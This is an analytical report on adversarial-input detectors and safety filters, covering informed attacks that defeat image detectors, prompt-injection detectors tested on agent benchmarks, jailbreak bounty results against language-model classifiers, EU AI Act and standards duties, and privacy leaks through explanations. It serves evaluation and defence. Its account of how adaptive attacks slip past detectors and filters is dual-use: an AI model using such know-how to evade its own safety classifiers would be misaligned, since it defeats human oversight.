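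Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew the type of detector and how its developers had trained it, but not its parameters. The third knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the least informed attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had.

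Attackers who knew which detector they faced defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows three results for handwritten digits. The last column gives the average size of the change the informed attacker needed, measured as an ℓ2 distance. The average was 2.05 without a detector.

| Detector | Caught when the attacker didn't know of it | Attack success when the attacker knew it | Size of change |
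|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" category in the classifier | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate neural network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Agreement between randomly varied networks | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The two detectors at first caught almost every altered image, but they made the attacker's task only slightly harder. A detector, like a classifier, calculates a score from pixels, so an attacker who knows the calculation can search for an image that fools both. The detectors had learned to recognise the traces of particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

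The detector based on randomly varied networks was the hardest to evade. It runs an image through the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. That result overstated the detector's strength, because a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

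Keeping the details of this detector secret gave little protection. When the attacker knew only its type and practised on a similar model, 90% of the altered digits still went undetected.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that one can turn any detector that is robust to all changes up to a size ε into a classifier that is robust to changes up to ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

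Suppose the X-ray detector is robust to changes of up to 2% in each pixel's brightness. The new classifier handles changes of up to 1% as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within 1% of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector labels an urgent X-ray correctly and an attacker then changes the image by up to 1%. If the detector labels the altered image, the label must be right, because the change is within the 2% that the detector can handle. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search in step 2 must find an image that the detector accepts, because the original X-ray is within 1% of the altered one.

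The search might find an image other than the original. That image is within 1% of the altered one, which is within 1% of the original, so it is within 2% of the original. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly. The detector accepted this image, so the label is "urgent" and the classifier gives the right answer.

The same reasoning underlies error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though the detector may again be slow and may reject more unaltered images. Letting a classifier reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand, which is useful but much less than many developers had claimed.

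### Checking published claims

The theorem gives reviewers a way to check a detector without attacking it. They can halve the limit in the developers' claim and ask whether anyone has built a classifier that robust. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where the developers had reported only error rates, he used a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

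One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false alarm rate and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier had a 5% error rate. Together, these figures amount to a claim of at least 56% robust accuracy. The table compares this claim and four others with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers Tramèr knew of, measured at half the perturbation limit.

| Images | Detector's limit | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half the limit |
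|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The claims in the first three rows would imply huge advances in robust classification that the developers never mentioned. Twelve of the 14 detectors had at least one claim of this kind. The last two rows are the exceptions, and their claims are plausible by this test but could still be false.

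Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. In one case, the limit on how much an attacker could change an image of a handwritten digit was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore turn a 3 into an ordinary 8, which no detector could reliably flag as altered.

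An auditor can still use the method by comparing a supplier's claims with the results of newer classifiers. A supplier that claimed 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a detector facing perturbations of up to 16/255 would in effect be claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier on RobustBench's leaderboard reaches 73.71%.

### What the slow classifier leaves open

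The weak point in this argument is step 2 of the construction, because searching every image within 1% of a million-pixel X-ray is far beyond any computer. A fast, robust detector therefore implies only a robust classifier that is too slow to use, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a detector even if no fast, robust classifier exists.

Tramèr responds that nobody knew how to use extra computing to make classifiers more robust. The obstacle seemed to be a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector does. A slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy would therefore have been almost as surprising as a fast one. He presents this as a reason to doubt the claims, not as proof that they were false.

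Results for certified defences fit Tramèr's view. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at a limit of 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem predicts. Tramèr acknowledges that this is weaker support than it looks, because unlimited computing power would clearly help with certification.

Later work has strengthened the objection about computing. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. They also cite experiments in which models that spent longer on a question resisted attacks better. However, the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on specially constructed tasks in which a question can have many valid answers,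 so it doesn't show that extra computation would make an image detector effective against attacks.

The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which the combined size of two changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure of a sticker or painted patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a list of the fields an applicant can falsify. For those threats, an auditor can't expose developers' overstated claims about a detector by halving a limit, and has to rely on adaptive attacks instead.

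### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Even a detector that performs as specified can produce mostly false alarms when malicious inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag nine malicious inputs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
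- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, finding the nine real attacks takes more than 800 hours.

People judging an alarm tend to overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is therefore what limits a system that detects intruders on a computer network. The figures above support this. A perfect detection rate would add one true alarm, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0009% for half of the alarms to be real.

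The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much work each one creates. With a 1% false alarm rate, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would get about one false alarm a day. That is manageable if an alarm only moves an image up the radiologist's list, but if it starts a security investigation, staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Laboratory tests often make detectors' alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, because the tests contain as many attacks as harmless inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, sets its threshold for a 2% false alarm rate and tests on equal numbers of clean and altered images. In such a test, if a detector caught 90% of attacks, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If only ten in a million inputs were attacks, fewer than one in 2,000 of its alarms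 would be correct.

### Which numbers to report

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. Many developers instead report AUROC, the area under a curve that shows the detection rate at every possible false alarm rate. This area equals the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. AUROC gives a lot of weight to false alarm rates that nobody would accept.

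Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve but catch very different shares of attacks at a low false alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores every attack above 90% of harmless inputs but below the other 10%. Its area is 0.9, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it catches no attacks. Another detector scores 80% of attacks above every harmless input and can't distinguish the rest from harmless ones. Its area is also 0.9, but it catches about 80% of attacks at the same false alarm rate.

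*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for detectors tested on language models. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, had the highest area, 0.897, and caught 8.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Jev, a model built to give probabilities for automated decisions, had a lower area, 0.871, but caught 12.5% at the same false alarm rate.

Testers also have to report how they measured the false alarm rate. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold so that at most one of 100 harmless queries (1%) raises an alarm. With so small a sample, the true rate has up to a one in five chance of being above 3%, so the separate test on the remaining queries matters more than the 1% target. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm.

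The detection rate means little unless the attacker in the test knows the detector. Some recent papers test against such an attacker, but others don't. *GraphRectify* and *USAD* include attacks on the detector and classifier together. The threat model in *VoteAlign* (2026), which aims for few false alarms, covers only attacks on the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests an attacker who knows the detector, but reports its main results as areas under the curve.

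An acceptance criterion for the X-ray detector could therefore read: "The detector raises false alarms on at most 1% of this hospital's own unaltered images. With the same settings, the system rejects or correctly labels at least 80% of urgent images altered by an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector and can change each pixel by up to 2%." The hospital should also ask for the false alarm rate among patients with rare diseases, who are likely to account for a disproportionate share of false alarms.

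### Filters for language models

An input filter for a language model is usually a smaller model that reads each prompt and estimates whether it is a harmful request. A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions hidden in material the language model reads, as in an indirect attack. If either one's score is too high, the system can block the text, ask a person to review it, or pass the request to a less capable model.

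Early detectors caught few attacks at low false alarm rates. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking about 3% of harmless use, and suggests that no provider would accept that.

Newer detectors can do much better, but a good score on one test is a poor predictor of the score on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on material that AI agents read while they work, such as calendar entries and database records. The table shows four of them, with detection rates measured at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives each detector's false alarm rate on AgentDojo at its normal setting.

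| Detector | BIPIA (emails, tables, code) | AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) | τ-bench (customer service) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which helps explain its BIPIA score. Horizon-Labs' detector had no training data in common with the three tests, but its developers had trained it on the kind of material agents read. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data in form, and that having seen an attack's wording before helps little. All these attacks were fixed, so detection rates would be lower against an attacker who targeted the detector.

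The chance of a false alarm during a task grows with each tool output checked. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated", which contains no instruction. An AgentDojo task involves three or four tool outputs on average, and one false alarm can stop the task, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of harmless tasks.

Filters can also mistake ordinary instructions for attacks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests filters on documents that a model looks up. An older Meta detector caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless documents, many of them how-to guides. A classifier from ProtectAI caught 88.8% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless documents. The lender would face the same difficulty, since "please pay the loan into my new account" is an instruction that an applicant might normally write.

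Malicious images are even harder to detect. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), GPT-4o detected an average of 38% of them, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller open model, detected none.

Using the "reject" answer to pass doubtful cases to a reviewer works only if the reviewer is good. Lan and colleagues let a fast detector decide the clear cases and sent the rest to GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send on more than 91.8% of all inputs, and it still blocked over 40% of the harmless ones. They had set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and in an earlier calibration it had flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. Attacks also made up 88% of the test inputs, far more than a lender would see.

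Anthropic has published much lower rates for filters with the narrower task of blocking detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters on prompts and replies raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut the rate to 0.05% of live traffic. A check of the model's own activations, which takes very little compute, screens everything, and a stronger filter examines only what that check flags. The first check can therefore raise many false alarms without causing refusals.

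In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester got the newer system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is better evidence than testing against a fixed list of attacks, because the testers could adapt. However, experts outside the bounty programme had broken an earlier two-stage version with substantial effort.

The rates also depend on how cautious a company wants to be. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed requests to a less capable model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests and some of the flagged ones were presumably harmful. Others were harmless questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that reduced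 biology-related switches by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin against misuse for hacking and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work.

A buyer may care more about how often attacks succeed than about how many a filter flags. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's safeguards together reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. This rate measures protection directly, but the buyer also needs to know how many harmless tasks the safeguards stopped.

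Filters are attractive because they need much less computation than the models they protect, but this may limit what they can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The model in the proof may be contrived, so the result doesn't mean that filters for existing models must fail, but it does give developers a reason to check replies as well as prompts. When Cunningham and colleagues had a filter read each reply together with its prompt, testers found about half as many serious failures per attempt as they had with separate filters.

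## Where detection belongs, and how the requirements affect one another

A hospital that buys a detector for its X-ray classifier has to decide who is responsible for the detector. Engineers could treat it as part of robustness, security staff as part of cybersecurity, data managers as part of data governance, and the compliance office as part of accountability. The choice matters because each group would test the detector and respond to its alarms differently.

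### Four possible places

The European guidelines of 2019 place resistance to attack, which researchers call adversarial robustness, under "technical robustness and safety". This grouping suits many detectors. A detector that measures how far an X-ray is from the training data reacts to a new scanner as well as to an attacker, so one team could handle both kinds of alarm. The team could also judge the detector and the classifier together, by the share of altered images that the system either rejects or labels correctly. Tramèr's proof that a robust detector implies a robust, if slow, classifier supports treating them as one problem. But engineers who usually test with noise and new scanners may never test against an attacker who knows the detector, a test that many published detectors have failed.

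Article 15(5) of the AI Act puts detection under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, a provider has to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that continues NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also treats attacks and their mitigation as a matter of security. Security staff assume that attackers adapt, and they already have procedures for investigating alarms. However, nobody knows the cause of an alarm when it goes off. Security staff can't read X-rays, and most alarms will come from rare diseases or faulty equipment.

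The case for placing detection under data governance is strongest for poisoned training data. The 2019 guidelines put data integrity there, and Article 10 of the Act requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. The records and hashes that expose deliberately changed labels also help trace honest mistakes. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), dataset quality and governance have their own draft standard, prEN 18284. But data governance does little against an X-ray that someone alters after the model is trained, or against a fraud ring whose loan repayments are real and correctly recorded.

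Accountability covers who has to act after an alarm, what they record and whom they tell. A detector is useless if nobody is responsible for its alarms. But an organisation could record every alarm perfectly and still have a detector that misses most attacks.

Security is the best main heading for detection, because a detector's test results mean little without a threat model, and security staff write the threat models. They don't have to run every check. The classifier's developers could search the training data for poisoned examples, as long as someone from security chooses the attacks for the trial. Radiologists would still look at every rejected image.

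### The draft European standard

prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard from CEN/CENELEC, follows Article 15(5) closely. It has separate parts on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and divides each into the five kinds of measure that the Act names. A further part covers generative AI. The table gives examples of the five measures for the X-ray classifier. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

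| Measure | Poisoned training images | Altered X-ray in use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept images only from known contributors | Restrict who can edit stored images |
| Detect | Look for images with unusual internal representations | Compare each file with its original hash |
| Respond | Withdraw the affected version of the classifier | Send the image to a radiologist |
| Resolve | Remove the images and retrain | Restore the original and close the attacker's account |
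| Control | Cap any one contributor's share of the data | Have a radiologist read every image eventually |

The draft defines "detect" as taking a measure "intended to identify the occurrence or attempted occurrence" of threats or attacks. Detection can take place during training, deployment or operation, so it includes both searching for poisoned images and checking each new X-ray. The definition depends on a measure's purpose, so a detector that misses nine attacks in ten would still meet it. A "control" limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. It can be organisational, such as a rule that every image must be read before it leaves the list.

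Some of the other definitions affect what a provider has to look for. The perturbation in an "adversarial example" must be small compared with a typical input, so the term covers a faint change to an X-ray but not a loan applicant who doubles her stated income. "Model evasion" has no such limit, so a lender's supplier should start from that term. "Data poisoning" includes tampering with data that a model looks up while it is running, so planting a false document in a chatbot's collection counts as poisoning even though nobody retrains the model.

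The testing chapter has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red teaming. Under adversarial testing, one heading concerns assumptions about what the attacker knows, which is encouraging because many detectors have failed against informed attackers. Another covers acceptance criteria in less than a page. None of the headings mentions false alarms. According to the scope, the document will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but these need not be numerical.

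CEN/CENELEC state that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and accept that some techniques are not mature or available for every kind of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible, since nobody has a reliable detector for every attack, but an assessor will have to judge whether the provider couldn't build a detector or didn't want to pay for one.

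The draft is dated May 2026. A Lithuanian listing, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), gives the public comment period as 15 May to 14 July. A catalogue entry, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. By 21 October 2026, the draft had not become a harmonised standard.

The draft could now move quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary rule that lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. If the January forecast holds, the European Commission will have almost 11 months to review the text before the cybersecurity duty applies to credit scorers.

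### Following one alarm

Suppose a hospital employee alters an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, so that the classifier will mark it routine. The detector rejects the image, and the system puts it at the top of the radiologist's list with the label "unusual". The radiologist reads it correctly, because a 2% change in brightness is too small for a person to see. The patient gets treatment within minutes, before anyone knows whether there was an attack.

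Meanwhile, a program compares the file's hash with the one the scanner stored. A match suggests a rare disease or a faulty scanner. If the hashes differ, the program looks for a record of an authorised edit, such as a radiographer cropping the image. Without such a record, the hospital treats the case as tampering.

The hospital could check the hash of every image, which would catch any change made after the scan and wouldn't raise false alarms about rare diseases. The detector would then add protection only against earlier changes, such as those made by someone who has taken over the scanner's software. A hospital with a limited budget should install the hash check first.

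The log should record the time, the file's hash, the versions of the classifier and detector, the detector's score and threshold, and the radiologist's finding. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital should also keep the altered file, because investigators may want to run it through a later version of the detector.

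A single alarm can expose more than one attack. If the employee altered five images and the detector had an independent 80% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one of them 99.97% of the time. The hospital could then check every file that the employee's account had touched. But the chances are rarely independent, because an attacker who has found one alteration that gets past the detector will use it again.

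Rejecting images also creates a new weakness for attackers to exploit. An attacker could crudely alter 300 images so that the detector rejects them. At four minutes each, they would take a radiologist 20 hours to read, and urgent patients would wait behind them. The hospital therefore needs a limit on rejections per hour, above which staff go back to reading images in order of arrival and call the security team.

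Whether the hospital has to report the attack depends on which law applies. In CEN/CENELEC's draft, an incident includes any event with the potential to compromise a system, so confirmed tampering would count even if the patient was not harmed. The laws on reporting set different thresholds. Nolte and colleagues call the EU's cybersecurity rules for such products a patchwork that is difficult to disentangle, and the table, which gives the deadlines in the laws as first adopted, supports this description.

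| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incidents, which for a medical device means only breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days in most cases |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | Failures of the device that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Hospital | Significant cybersecurity incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
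| GDPR, Article 33 | Hospital | Unlawful alteration of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

If the detector works, the manufacturer probably has nothing to report, because the device did what it was designed to do. If the detector misses the altered X-ray and a radiologist happens to find the collapsed lung an hour later, the manufacturer may have to report a failure that could have killed someone. In both cases, the hospital may have to report the altered X-ray under the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for several kinds of incident report and a longer deadline for reporting under the GDPR.

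### Using explanations to detect attacks

A measure that helps meet one requirement can make another easier or harder to meet. Adversarial training, for example, usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) stress in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that organisations have to trade off security against accuracy and other qualities. The evidence is much stronger for some conflicts than for others, and in a few cases two requirements support each other.

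Explanations could help detect attacks, because an altered image may get the wrong label for unusual reasons. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) calculated SHAP values, which show how much each unit in a network's internal layers contributed to each possible label. They then trained a second network to tell the patterns of ordinary images from those of altered ones. On handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the second network detected altered images with high accuracy, including images from kinds of attack that were absent from its training data.

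Those results say little about an attacker who knows that the detector looks at explanations. Such an attacker can search for an image that fools the classifier and has an innocent explanation:

minimise [ classification loss + λ × (difference between the explanation and an innocent one) ], with the change no larger than ε

The classification loss is low when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this approach on image classifiers with several kinds of heat map. It produced images that the classifiers mislabelled but whose heat maps closely resembled those of unaltered images, so a person checking the heat maps would have seen nothing unusual.

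Zhang and colleagues attacked heat maps of the input, not SHAP values for internal layers, so they did not show that this particular detector fails. Relying on it would still be unwise, because its signal is also calculated from pixels, and researchers had already manipulated explanations without changing the model's answer. The detector's benefit has been proven only for fixed attacks, so any benefit against adaptive ones is an assumption. Calculating SHAP values for every X-ray would also slow the system down.

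### Robust models and readable explanations

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training has the welcome side effect of making an image classifier's gradients tend to follow the outlines of the object in the picture, while the gradients of ordinary classifiers look like noise.

For a linear model, the reason is a matter of geometry. Suppose the score is *w* · *x*, where *x* is the image and *w* the list of weights, and the label changes when the score crosses zero. The gradient is then *w* itself, and the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is:

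distance = |*w* · *x*| / ‖*w*‖

If a linear classifier with no bias term has weights (0.6, 0.8), they point in the same direction as the two-pixel image (3, 4), and the image's distance from the decision boundary is 5. With weights of (0.96, −0.28), the distance is 1.76. The weights are the model's gradient, so for a given image, the model is hardest to fool when its gradient looks most like the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved this link for linear models in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, and found in experiments that it is weaker for neural networks.

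A map that resembles the image is not necessarily faithful, since an edge detector would produce one too. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked pixels by gradient size, then trained new models on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If the ranking is right, the highest-ranked pixels should be far more useful. They generally were for adversarially trained models, but often weren't for ordinary ones.

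Robustness and explanation therefore seem to support each other here. The evidence is good for photographs, but the benefit is likely but less certain for chest X-rays, where the signs of disease can be faint textures with no outline. If adversarial training makes the classifier ignore such textures, its heat maps will be clearer, but it will miss disease in more patients.

### What explanations reveal to outsiders

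Explanations can also help someone copy a model. Suppose a credit scorer multiplies each of 30 fields by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. An outsider who sees only scores has to submit 31 well-chosen applications to work out the 30 weights and the constant. If the lender also shows the gradient, one application is enough. The gradient is the list of weights, and the outsider can then calculate the constant from the score.

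The advantage extends to neural networks. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proves that an outsider who can ask for gradients can reconstruct a network with one hidden layer, using a number of queries that doesn't grow with the number of input fields. In the paper's experiments, methods that used gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than methods that used only predictions.

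A copy harms the supplier's business and weakens the system's security, because an attacker with white-box access to the copy can use it to develop altered inputs, then try them on the real system. Under CEN/CENELEC's definition, extracting a model's parameters is a confidentiality attack, and such attacks exploit a system's observable outputs. Explanations are observable outputs, so a supplier that offers them should include them in its confidentiality tests.

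Explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested whether an attacker could use a model's explanation of a record to tell whether the model had trained on that record. Gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of this information. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training examples, and the explanation partly reflects that distance. If a classifier was trained only on X-rays of tuberculosis patients and healthy volunteers, learning that someone's scan was in the training data would narrow down their medical history considerably.

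Laboratory experiments have shown that explanation conflicts with confidentiality, but how much this matters in practice depends on what a lender discloses. A website that shows gradients for any invented application is an easy target. A letter to each rejected applicant reveals much less, although a fraud ring could pool its letters. If the lender scores applications with a weighted sum of 30 fields, 30 letters could be enough to reconstruct the approval rule, provided each exactly described a different borderline application. The lender can round its figures, limit repeat applications and watch for clusters of similar ones, and still give honest applicants a true reason.

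### Who gets the false alarms

A detector can have a low false alarm rate overall but a high one for a small group. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 unaltered X-rays, 200 of them from patients with rare lung diseases. The detector wrongly flags 40 of those 200 and 60 of the other 9,800. Its overall false alarm rate is 1%, as the contract requires, but X-rays from patients with rare diseases make up 2% of the total and 40% of the false alarms.

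Studies of related systems provide evidence of this problem. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They used five collections of images and text, including chest X-rays. Declining doubtful cases raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven programs that claim to recognise AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers, but very few by American schoolchildren.

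Neither experiment involved detectors of altered inputs, so unequal false alarms are likely for those detectors but not proven. A group with few training examples is unusual by definition, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs may wrongly flag its members more often.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. At the hospital, a false alarm moves a patient up the list, so people with rare diseases may even benefit. At the lender, one could mean a two-week delay or a refusal. Recent immigrants, whose employment records are often short or foreign, would be at particular risk. The lender should therefore report, for each group, the false alarm rate, how long people wait for a decision, and how many give up. If the false alarm rates differ, speeding up the manual check may be easier than making the detector fairer.

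### Reasons that the operator wants to keep secret

Suppose a musician with 14 employers in one year applies for a loan, the detector flags the application as probably false, and the lender refuses it automatically. When she asks why, the lender replies that any answer would help fraudsters.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. If the detector has been tested successfully against an attacker who knows how it works, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, describing its general method does little to help attackers. If it works only because nobody knows about it, it is a poor detector, and the lender probably won't be able to keep it secret anyway.

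Revealing exact limits, however, is likely to make explanations conflict with fraud detection. If the letter says that the lender checks every stated income above €6,000 a month, the next fraudster can claim €5,900. Estimates of how much fraud such letters would cause rest mostly on assumptions. The lender can still tell the musician that her list of employers caused the refusal and that contracts or bank statements would resolve the doubt. This gives her what she needs to contest the decision, and a fraudster learns only that the lender may ask for documents.

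Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or court decides how much the person may see of a trade secret. The same procedure would suit a detector's limits, but the ruling was not about security, and a lender could argue that other rules apply. Article 86 of the AI Act also allows exceptions under EU or national law.

How a lender classifies its detector could matter even more, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly leaves out AI that detects financial fraud. If the check is part of the credit scorer, the musician can invoke Article 86 once that article applies, but if the lender buys the same check as a separate fraud detector, she may have only her rights under the GDPR. An authority that receives her complaint should establish which system caused the refusal before it accepts that the lender owes her no explanation under the Act.
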